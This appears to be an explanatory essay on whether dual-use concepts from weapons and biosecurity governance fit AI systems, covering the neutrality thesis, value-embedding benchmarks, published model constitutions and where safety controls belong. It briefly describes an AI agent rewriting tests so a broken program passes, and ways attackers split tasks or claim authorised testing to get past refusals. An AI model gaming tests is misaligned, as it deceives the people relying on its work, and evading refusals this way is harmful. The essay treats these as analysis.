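# How Far Dual-Use Reasoning from Weapons Governance Applies to AI Systems

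## What does "dual use" mean, and what does weapons control assume?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a wider sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have long had to decide who may buy machine tools, chemicals or electronics that ordinary factories need but weapons programmes could also use. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the idea to their own field. They compare AI systems to guns, nuclear material or dangerous pathogens, and often conclude that governments should monitor who has these systems and what those people do with them.

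Reasoning from weapons control applies to AI systems only as far as they resemble weapons. A rifle has no part in deciding whom it shoots, whereas some AI systems work toward a goal through steps that no person chose. The comparison therefore depends on whether the danger of an AI system comes from the people who operate it or from the system itself.

### Two meanings of dual use

The older meaning of "dual use" is the one used in export control. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and related goods. It began work in 1996, after the end of the Cold War had made an earlier East–West regime obsolete. According to its *About Us* page, members keep two lists. The munitions list has 22 entries for items specially designed for military use. The other list covers dual-use goods and technologies, including electronics, computers, lasers and navigation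 equipment. Each state decides for itself whether to allow a particular sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) puts the same idea into binding law. Its definition covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including anything that could help someone design, make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The definition applies whether or not anyone thinks the military use is wrong, so a laser that suits both a hospital and an air force is dual-use regardless of which air force would use it.

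The wider meaning took hold in biology. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report, gives the arms-control usage and also describes a "dual use dilemma" in which the same technologies serve both human betterment and bioterrorism. For example, many of the methods for making weakened live vaccines against viral diseases also have offensive applications.

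US officials then narrowed this broad idea to something they could administer. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, gives the 2012 definition of "dual use research of concern" as life-science research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with serious consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2012 and 2014 rules covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment.

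The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced those rules in July 2026 and dropped the list of agents. The policy defines dangerous research by what the work does to an organism, for example by making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. Research meets the definition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" such a result and could seriously harm society.

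The two meanings only partly overlap. In *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania called the older sense more strategic and the newer one more moral. A highly lethal poxvirus has obvious malign uses but doubtful military ones, because an army could not control it after release. A drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress has a beneficial military use.

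The moral sense could also cover everything, since even a kitchen knife can kill. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, proposed limiting the term to things that people actually have the capacity and willingness to misuse, rather than anything that could possibly be misused. Whether an object is dual use would then depend partly on the world around it, and its classification could change as its potential misusers change.

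Firearms are dual-use in the moral sense but not the legal one, because export law usually treats them as plain weapons. The first entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers rifles, handguns and machine guns, with narrow exceptions for antiques, handguns specially designed for slaughtering or tranquilising animals, and smooth-bore guns for hunting or sport that are neither fully automatic nor specially designed for military use. A modern centre-fire hunting rifle stays on the list even if its owner only shoots deer. When writers call guns dual-use, they mean that the same pistol can be used by a householder in self-defence or by a robber. That idea leads easily to the neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts contain no values, so only their uses can be good or bad.

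### The tools of weapons control

Governments and institutions rely on six main tools.

- *Licensing of holders.* Many states let a private person own a gun only after an official has checked that person's record and circumstances.
- *Control of materials.* States guard and count the scarce ingredient of a weapon. Nuclear weapons are the standard case, because nobody can build one without enriched uranium or plutonium.
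- *Export licences.* A firm in the EU needs an authorisation to send any item on the regulation's main list out of the Union. "Export" includes making software available online to people abroad, and even describing a technology over the telephone. Some governments now license exports of AI chips in a similar way.
- *End-use checks.* An exporter must tell the authorities who will use the item, in which country and for what, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the regulation. Even an unlisted item needs a licence once the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for a weapon of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.
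- *Limits on publication.* The U.S. Government's 2026 policy suggests that journal editors give manuscripts on potentially dangerous research a stricter review than ordinary peer review.
- *Outright bans.* The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first arms control agreement to ban an entire class of weapons, as the National Research Council notes.

### Four assumptions behind the tools

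Each of these tools works well only if certain things are true of the object it controls, even though none includes a theory of what a weapon is. Four such assumptions recur.

One assumption is that the object is inert until somebody uses it. Control of materials depends on this most. Guards can secure plutonium because it cannot leave the building or become a bomb on its own. Licensing depends on it too, because an official examines the buyer before the sale, and that check is enough only if the item does nothing of consequence until the buyer acts. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy treats designs in much the same way. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. Otherwise, its restrictions start to apply when a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

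Pathogens are an exception because they multiply and can escape. Biologists therefore practice both biosafety, which guards against accidental exposure and release, and biosecurity, which guards against theft and deliberate misuse. Landmines are another exception because the victim sets them off, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines.

Weapons control also assumes that harm comes from people who intend it. Licensing holders and checking end use both depend on this assumption. A background check is used to guess what someone will want to do with a gun, and the European Union's regulation applies to unlisted goods when they "are or may be intended" for a forbidden purpose. The same pump can therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another. Screening buyers' motives does little to prevent accidents with weapons, so other rules on storage, training and product safety are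 needed to prevent those. The new American definition of dangerous biological research partly drops the assumption about intent, because it can cover a scientist who wants only to make a vaccine if the experiment carries a substantial risk of producing a more dangerous organism.

A third assumption is that whoever possesses an object controls what it does. Licensing of holders, control of materials and export licences all depend on this. An official can learn something useful from the name of the end-user on an application only if that end-user will direct the item. Export officials fear diversion, meaning that the goods end up with somebody else through resale or theft. Licence forms do not cover goods that stay with their lawful owner but act against the owner's wishes.

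Controlling possession works less well for knowledge. Once an author publishes a method, every reader has it too, so limits on publication have to take effect before release. The National Research Council thought the same difficulty extended to biology as a whole. Because the information was online and the equipment was available worldwide, its committee called it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens as states restrict fissile material.

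Finally, officials have to be able to tell good uses from bad ones. End-use checks and publication review require this, and so, less obviously, does the ban on biological weapons. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons but allows research for peaceful or protective purposes. An inspector who finds a culture of anthrax therefore cannot tell whether it violates the ban without knowing what it is for.

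The National Research Council judges that nobody can draw the line between legitimate and forbidden biological research in advance or in categorical terms, or confirm it by watching from a distance. In Project Clear Vision, for example, American researchers set out between 1997 and 2000 to recreate Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The United States maintains that the work was defensive, as The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* recounts, but an outside observer would have seen people building a device for germ warfare.

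So weapons control can still work when some of its assumptions fail. When one fails, governments add another layer of rules, as they did with biosafety. A single mismatch between AI and weapons would not make the comparison useless. Its usefulness depends more on how many assumptions fail at once for the same system, and whether any additional rule can make up for those failures.

### Terms for AI systems

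In AI, a developer is an organisation that trains a model. The model is the trained network itself, separate from the product or setting it runs in, and its weights are the numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further. An operator is a person or organisation that puts an AI system to use. A bank that builds a customer helpline on another company's model is an operator but not a developer. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself, such as running code or sending messages.

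These roles complicate the idea of possession. The bank may run its helpline without holding the weights, which can stay on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights instead, thousands of strangers may hold working copies.

AI is dual-use in both meanings of the term. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed out that people can use AI systems, and the knowledge of how to build them, for civilian or military ends and for beneficial or harmful ones. For example, software that finds security flaws in programs can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues compared AI in this respect to human intelligence, which is much broader than a centrifuge or a virus. AI might therefore be hard to capture in a list of controlled items.

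This breadth most reduces distinguishability, meaning how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), which centres on this term, rates distinguishability as relatively low for foundation models, the large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. A model that assists with medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Hickey found the problem at every stage from training data to deployment, though computing power seemed the most promising model input for telling civilian and military uses apart.

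Harm from AI can also arise in ways that call for different remedies. Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm intentionally. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write thousands of emails, each appearing to come from a friend or colleague of the recipient. Brundage and colleagues covered only intentional harm in their report and left unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety.

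A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer and operator did not intend. Suppose a software company tells an agent to fix a program until it passes all its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. This differs from a mistake, such as misreading a line of code, because the agent is competently pursuing the wrong aim. An identity check might have kept the fraudster from using the language model, but it would have found no problem with the software company, which only wanted a working program.

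## Can a gun or an AI system be good or bad in itself?

The software company meant no harm, so people would naturally say that something was wrong with its agent. The neutrality thesis holds that only uses can be good or bad, so under it this cannot be a moral criticism. If the thesis is true of AI systems as well as guns, regulators have good reason to concentrate on who holds a system and for what purpose. They also have reason to examine what developers build into a system if the thesis is false of AI.

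Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves, while many engineers and much of the public assume it. Its fullest defence is "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", a 2014 paper by the philosopher Joseph Pitt.

### Pitt's argument

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's reasoning in three steps:

1. If artefacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
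2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues that nobody can find a value in an artefact, using his opponents' favourite example. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that Robert Moses, a New York city planner, made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses so that Black people who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but philosophers on both sides still use it as a thought experiment. Pitt asks where the racism is on the blueprint. He argues that the clearance figure is only a distance, like many others on the blueprint, and that the bridge itself consists of stone and pavement, while a value has no colour or weight.

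Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player. He thinks an artefact's effects don't settle the question either, because they can run against the designer's wishes. Low bridges might have led manufacturers to sell lower, cheaper buses, which would have carried Black passengers to the beach after all.

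The "trivial sense" in the conclusion comes from a point about risk. An engineer deciding whether a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings is safe enough has to weigh money against safety, and the finished ceiling reflects that choice. Pitt accepts this, but he thinks it is true of every human decision and so is not special to technology.

The argument rests on Pitt's definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Miller objects that this definition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is unclear how a material object could contain an endorsement. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open where values can be found.

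### Must embedded values be identifiable?

Miller also rejects Pitt's demand that embedded values be identifiable, because whether a value is present doesn't depend on whether anyone can detect it. For example, high bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work well partly because most passers-by never wonder what they are for.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds this reply unsuccessful. The bars show that a value can be hard to notice, but a historian or designer who investigated could work out their purpose. To refute Pitt's demand, a critic would need an example of a value that nobody could identify, and it is hard to see how the critic could describe the example without identifying the value. A critic would do better to show that people can identify values in artefacts.

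### Where critics find the values

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and its designed properties can do so in suitable conditions. Their example is a sea dike, whose function of protecting land from flooding can hardly be separated from the value of safety. By contrast, a kitchen knife's function is to cut. Cutting vegetables may help somebody stay healthy, but health is not part of that function.

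The dike is a good counterexample to the claim that artefacts never embody values, but van de Poel and Kroes's account has a problem in the weight it puts on intention. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) sets out an objection by the philosopher Michael Klenk that two engineers could make physically identical objects for different purposes. A pistol made for target shooting and an identical one made for the police would then embody different values, although no inspection of the pistols could reveal this. The value would also stay fixed from the moment of design, however people later used the object. Tollon adds that if intention determines an object's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads, which is close to Pitt's view.

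Peter-Paul Verbeek, another philosopher of technology, looks instead at what an artefact does to its user. He writes that a gun "helps to define situations and agents". It turns its holder into a potential gunman and an adversary into a potential victim, so when somebody is shot, the agency belongs to the gun and the person together.

Miller sympathises with this approach but doubts that it can persuade anyone who does not already agree, because it relies on a description of experience, and experiences differ. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and believed that he would eventually pull the trigger. There is no obvious way to decide which of them was right about guns.

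Part of Verbeek's claim holds despite this doubt. Someone facing a loaded rifle is in danger whether or not its holder feels like a gunman. That danger depends on what the rifle allows its holder to do, and Klenk bases his own account on this.

Klenk's central concept is "affordance", a term from ecological psychology for an action that an object makes possible for a given user in given circumstances. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value when there is reason to welcome or oppose what it enables people to do. The desk affords writing even if nobody ever writes at it, so the value does not depend on actual use. The value can also change with circumstances, unlike the intentions of a designer who has died.

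Almost anything affords killing in some circumstances, however, so the account needs a way to distinguish a rifle from a spoon. Tollon proposes grading affordances by their force. Both an AK-47 and a small handgun can kill, but he considers the AK-47 more "demanding" because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun might be meant only for self-defence. This grading again depends on the makers' intentions. Comparing the weapons' range and rate of fire, which anyone can measure, would be safer. Even then, the comparison supports ranking one gun as worse than another more readily than it supports a judgement about guns in general.

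Affordances also depend on the society around the object. *On Guns and other Devices*, an undated essay, recounts how the Tokugawa rulers of Japan collected guns and brought gunmakers under government control. Fighting with a sword took years of training, which only the upper class received, but an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai. Guns therefore tended to make Japanese society more equal, whoever held them, and whether that was good depends on one's view of samurai rule.

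### A test for dual-use objects

Miller's own answer to Pitt is that an artefact embodies a value if its function is itself value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. This is a sufficient condition, so an artefact that doesn't meet it might still embody a value.

The clearest case comes from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, which Miller discusses. Unlike ordinary crematorium furnaces, the camp furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, since no mourners would come to collect them. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for combining these features.

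A pistol is a much less clear case. The features that let a robber threaten a shopkeeper also let the shopkeeper resist, so they are weak evidence that the pistol is for one purpose rather than the other. The same is true of most dual-use objects. Even if a pistol's function is simply to wound or kill, whether that makes it bad depends on whether killing in self-defence is wrong, which is a question about use.

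Heyndels gives the most general explanation of what was wrong with Pitt's search for values among the stone and pavement. A purely physical description of an artefact leaves out its function as well as its values. Such a description of a car with a dead battery would not show that the car is faulty, yet any mechanic can tell that it is. Researchers routinely identify functions empirically. Biologists work out what the heart does and why animals have one, and historians use archives to establish what a planner wanted from a bridge. Once researchers know what an artefact is for, and that people mostly use it that way, they can ask whether that function is good or bad.

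Heyndels extends this to functions that nobody intended. In 2009 a video showed an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but failed to track a Black man's. The camera could contribute to inequality even if its designers were not hostile to Black users, and tests can establish that it did.

Pitt could answer that such research identifies only the function, while the moral judgement comes from the person assessing it. But the same is true of actions. A witness can establish that one man shot another, but judging that this was wrong is a further step. This answer therefore gives no special reason to locate values in uses rather than in objects.

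Miller also argues that the result is not trivial, because artefacts last. A society can turn against segregation while bridges built to enforce it still stand. The New York subway could once have been built to accommodate disabled passengers, but altering it now would mean digging up much of the system. AI models are easier to change than tunnels, at least while the developer keeps the weights private. Once the developer publishes them, copies with the original faults can remain in circulation even after it corrects its own version.

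The dispute also affects what governments should do. Licensing better suits a neutral artefact, because officials should weigh its good uses against its bad ones before allowing it. An outright ban better suits an artefact that embodies a serious evil, since Miller argues that nobody should build one even in an emergency where it might help. Someone who thinks artefacts are neutral could defend nearly the same rule by predicting that people will misuse the object, but Miller considers this a weaker reason because a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

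Pitt's thesis covers all artefacts, so a single exception would refute it. The dike and the furnaces are good candidates, but even if they are exceptions, it does not follow that pistols or AI systems are too.

### Can an AI system have values of its own?

Under Pitt's definition of values, a bridge has none because it has no preferences and makes no choices, but the same definition makes it harder for him to deny that AI can have values. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that an artificial agent ranks its options and acts on the ranking. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, picks moves that bring it closer to winning. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that if an agent can work towards winning at Go, it can also work towards a morally better state of affairs, and would then meet both of Pitt's conditions for having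 a value.

Their evidence comes from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. Pan and colleagues labelled the scenes and actions for killing, stealing, manipulation and other wrongdoing. In one game, a masked hunter called Sir Percy Renfrew holds the player at gunpoint until a friend distracts him. The player can then shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Eliminating him counts as an achievement, so an agent rewarded only for achievements has an incentive to shoot.

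Pan and colleagues tried two ways of making agents behave better. In the first, they started with a reinforcement learning agent, which plays repeatedly and learns how much reward to expect from each action. They added an "artificial conscience", a separate language model trained on examples of everyday moral judgement. The conscience takes a short first-person sentence describing each available action, such as "I smuggle the book out of the store without paying", and scores how immoral the action is. A high score lowers the action's expected reward, so the agent chooses it less often. In the second, they instructed a language model to play as a good and moral person.

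Swoboda and Lauwaert compared each agent with its own unmodified version. The reinforcement learning agent with a conscience behaved better in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 with ethical instructions was slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. It did best overall when also instructed not to care about achievements.

The result shows that people can change how an agent ranks its options and that its behavior changes too. It is weaker evidence that the agents acquired particular values. Swoboda and Lauwaert hold that an agent embodies a value only if its choices reliably uphold that value. They name honesty as a value that AI can embody, yet both agents became more deceptive. They suggest that the conscience's training examples did not clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as wrong, but they lacked the data to check.

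The instructed version of GPT-4 behaved well because of a paragraph of instructions that an operator could delete or replace with the opposite. A defender of neutrality can say that the model remained a neutral instrument and that the values belonged to whoever wrote the paragraph. The artificial conscience is a better example for Swoboda and Lauwaert because it takes part in every choice the agent makes, although someone with full access to the system could remove it too.

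These results also date from 2023 and concern agents playing text games, while current agents run code and send messages in the real world. A value that guides a model in one setting may not guide it in another. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models struggled to apply the guidelines the company published in 2023 to new situations, which was one reason Anthropic replaced them in January 2026. This evidence covers one training method at one company and does not measure how often the values failed, but it suggests that good behaviour in familiar cases is a poor guide to behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

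### Having values without being a moral agent

A sea dike can embody safety without deserving praise for it. Calling something a moral agent is a much stronger claim than saying it embodies a value. It usually means that the thing can do right or wrong, and perhaps that it can be held responsible for what it does.

In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Kroes and Verbeek write that traditional ethics morally assesses only agents and their acts. On this view, calling a gun bad is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy, and so is the slogan that guns are neutral. One can avoid this conclusion by arguing either that some artefacts are agents or that artefacts embody values because people make them for particular ends. The second argument does not require artefacts to be agents.

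The philosopher James Moor drew finer distinctions for machines, and Swoboda and Lauwaert use them to limit their own claim. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent. It gives customers honest information about their accounts because its programmers built it to, but it has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent uses an internal model of what is right to choose what to do. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and the other qualities normally found in humans. Swoboda and Lauwaert classify their agents as explicit and do not argue that any AI system is a full ethical agent.

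It is less clear why a machine would need an internal representation of honesty to embody it. Swoboda and Lauwaert say elsewhere that the neutrality thesis fails if an artefact's design gives good reason to expect effects in line with a value. A well-made cash machine meets that condition without representing honesty. The stronger reason to care about the representation is that it may allow an agent to apply the value in situations its designers never considered.

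Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in a 2004 paper that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts with some autonomy, adapts its behaviour and can cause moral good or harm. They separated moral agency from responsibility, so a harmful program might warrant correction or removal but not blame. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They matter morally because people build intentions into them, but they have no mental states and so no intentions of their own to act on.

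Much of this disagreement is about what something must be like to count as an "agent". Both sides can accept that a program's design makes harm more likely and that somebody should change it. For example, people can say that the agent that rewrote its company's tests had a bad disposition, and retrain it, without deciding whether it did wrong. Who should answer for the damage is a separate question.

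Tollon describes a middle position that Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn call the weak neutrality thesis. It holds that an artefact can make a moral difference without being an agent. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, believing that it contains an atomic bomb. If it does, ten million people die. If the suitcase is empty, nobody is hurt. The terrorist's intention is the same in both cases, but the bomb changes the consequences and therefore how we judge the act. The thesis fits a bomb well but an AI agent less well, because the bomb only determines what happens once the button is pressed, whereas an AI agent may also choose what action to take.

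### Is AI violent by design?

Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, go further than the other critics of neutrality. They accept that AI can do good in medicine, research and education, but argue that it has a particularly violent potential. One of their reasons is universality, meaning that AI systems serve many purposes, not all of them predictable, and that this openness has carried over into the technologies of war. Another reason is autonomy, since AI makes it possible to divide an attack into steps, such as identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy, that no longer need a person.

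The best objection is that a potential for violence does not make something violent. A technology's universality supports calling it dual-use, the description Bächle and Bareis reject, because a dual-use technology is one with both peaceful and military purposes. If a possible violent use were enough, steel and electricity would also be inherently violent, and the phrase "inherently violent" would no longer distinguish some technologies from others.

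Their point about autonomy is stronger because it concerns how a system works as well as what someone might do with it. A machine that selects and attacks people without human involvement is a plausible example of violence by design, and it could well satisfy Miller's condition. But the violence comes from the targets and weapons that its builders gave it. Another system could use the same ability to carry out a series of steps alone to reorder stock for a warehouse. The argument therefore applies to particular systems rather than to AI as a whole. They do identify a real change, however. A person who has to approve each step of an attack can refuse, and automation can remove that opportunity.

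### Writing down a model's character

Some developers publish accounts of the character they want a model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic released on 21 January 2026, sets out the company's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, report that the document is 84 pages long and intended mainly for Claude itself to read. They say Anthropic tries to instil the values by giving Claude the reasons behind them.

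*Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, explains that the company also uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude helps to produce the training material, which includes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings connect this process to Pitt's definition, because Anthropic is trying to produce a system that prefers some options to others on moral grounds that the company has written down in advance.

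An episode from late 2025 partly answers Pitt's question about where the values are. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own core values, which nobody could do with a bridge. The text was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It seemed to come from training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used such a document there.

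However, Weiss recovered a text about values, and a model can reproduce a description of honesty without being honest, just as a person can recite a professional code and still break it. Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish between the value designers intend, the value an artefact embodies and the value realised in its use. A published constitution is good evidence of the intended value. Evidence for the other two has to come from the model's behaviour, including in situations its training did not cover and under pressure to act differently.

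A constitution also does not establish that its values are right or that Claude is a moral agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the mainline models available to the general public, and the company states that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A customer who buys one of those models cannot rely on the document to know what values, if any, Anthropic tried to give the model.

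## Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

A developer that trains a model to be honest or cautious is trying to put safety into the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this can do little against misuse. They compare building a model nobody can misuse to building a computer nobody can use for bad things. If they are right, regulators have good reason to look mainly at users, as they do with dual-use goods, even if a model, unlike a pistol, can have values.

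### The same email, honest or fraudulent

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling an accounts clerk that a supplier's invoice is due today and asking her to open the attachment. If the sender is the supplier and the attachment is an invoice, the email is routine business. If the attachment installs software that steals passwords, the email is phishing, a fraud in which a message tricks its recipient into giving away access or information. The wording can be identical either way, and the sender adds the attachment after the model has finished.

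Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to argue that a model cannot reliably refuse harmful requests while granting harmless ones, because the harm depends on how someone uses the output, and the model usually has no information about that use. In their small tests, models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people. The only sure way to prevent this would be to build a model that refuses to write any emails, but that model would also be useless to honest marketers.

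They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This could be more effective than lying, because research they cite found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

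Inspectors face a similar problem with a culture of anthrax, but they may be able to visit the laboratory and read its records. A user can tell a model what an email is for, but the model usually has no way to check. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's activity, since hundreds of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't do this for copies that other people run.

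The argument fits a chatbot better than an AI agent. A chatbot only writes the email, but Narayanan and Kapoor also considered a future system that could research a target on social media, write the email, take over the account, copy its data and hide the traces. Such a system would have plenty of evidence of what the email was for. An attacker could still split the job between several sessions or claim to be running an authorised security test, so the extra context would help but not solve the problem.

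### Can anyone make a general-purpose device safe?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. In his view, a developer could prevent misuse of a model only by keeping it from the public and offering a narrow service instead. He feared that this would concentrate power in the companies with full access and give everyone else a strong motive to steal the weights. He preferred rules on risky applications and on connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure.

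However, a guarantee is a very high standard. Manufacturers design many colour copiers not to reproduce banknotes. A criminal can still use one to copy a forged invoice, but the restriction makes counterfeiting harder and barely affects honest users. A restriction on a model could be worthwhile for the same reason.

Howard also argued that models only calculate numbers and cannot cause harm until somebody uses them, so developing a model cannot be harmful. This assumes that an object is inert until used, which is true of weights stored on a disk, but developers now run their models extensively during training. For example, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained a model by reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, using sandboxes (closed-off environments where a model can run code). Howard could reply that this counts as use, but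 then rules on use would have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a wider position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

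Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and qualified this position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own progress by building better AI systems. Most recently, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment, or training models to pursue the aims people intend, is only one part and society's resilience becomes central.

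The 2024 essay also said that aligning models was not useless, so this is not a reversal. But the comparison with electricity gives less support to controls on use than that essay did. Electrical safety depends on the insulation and fuses that manufacturers build into their products, as well as on wiring rules and trained electricians.

### When the model is the right place to act

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the larger system or the setting where people use it. He thought that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His view is compatible with much of the original essay, which allowed a few exceptions. One was sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

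A rough calculation shows when a model should refuse a whole category of requests. Let *p* be the share of those requests that come from people who mean harm, *H* the average harm that each refusal to such a person would prevent, and *B* the average benefit that an honest user would lose. Refusing is then worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose one request in 10,000 for a business email comes from a fraudster. Refusing all such requests is worthwhile only if the harm prevented per fraudster is more than 9,999 times the loss to each honest user. That is unlikely, since most fraudsters could write the email themselves. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are different, because few honest users need them and the harm could be enormous. A model can help with the emails and refuse the nerve agent instructions by recognising the kind of request, without knowing the user's intention.

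*H* is smaller when the same help is available elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. With other researchers, they judged that open models added little risk by automating the detection of software flaws but substantial risk by producing sexual images of people without their consent.

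A correction to their essay follows similar reasoning. They had listed these non-consensual images as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person in the image consented. They agreed, but still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, but not all requests for emails.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a model's general abilities and the controls its developer adds. "Downstream" safety is safety engineers' older practice, dating from around 1950, of assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may need limits on its force because it touches frail residents who move unpredictably. A factory robot mainly endangers the technicians who service it, so what matters most there may be a way to switch off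 its autonomy before they start work.

This tradition largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. One car-industry standard lets engineers assess a part separately from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. An electric motor might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, so engineers have to analyse every possible arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

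The same tradition also gives a reason to work on the model. Engineers look for common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. If thousands of products run on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them. Each operator can add protection to its own product, but the developer is usually best placed to fix the model.

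### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot reported how much a developer could reduce one dangerous ability in a model. It was preparing to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training its earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. Moonshot intended to publish the weights, so it could not rely on monitoring users' accounts.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased training. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks.

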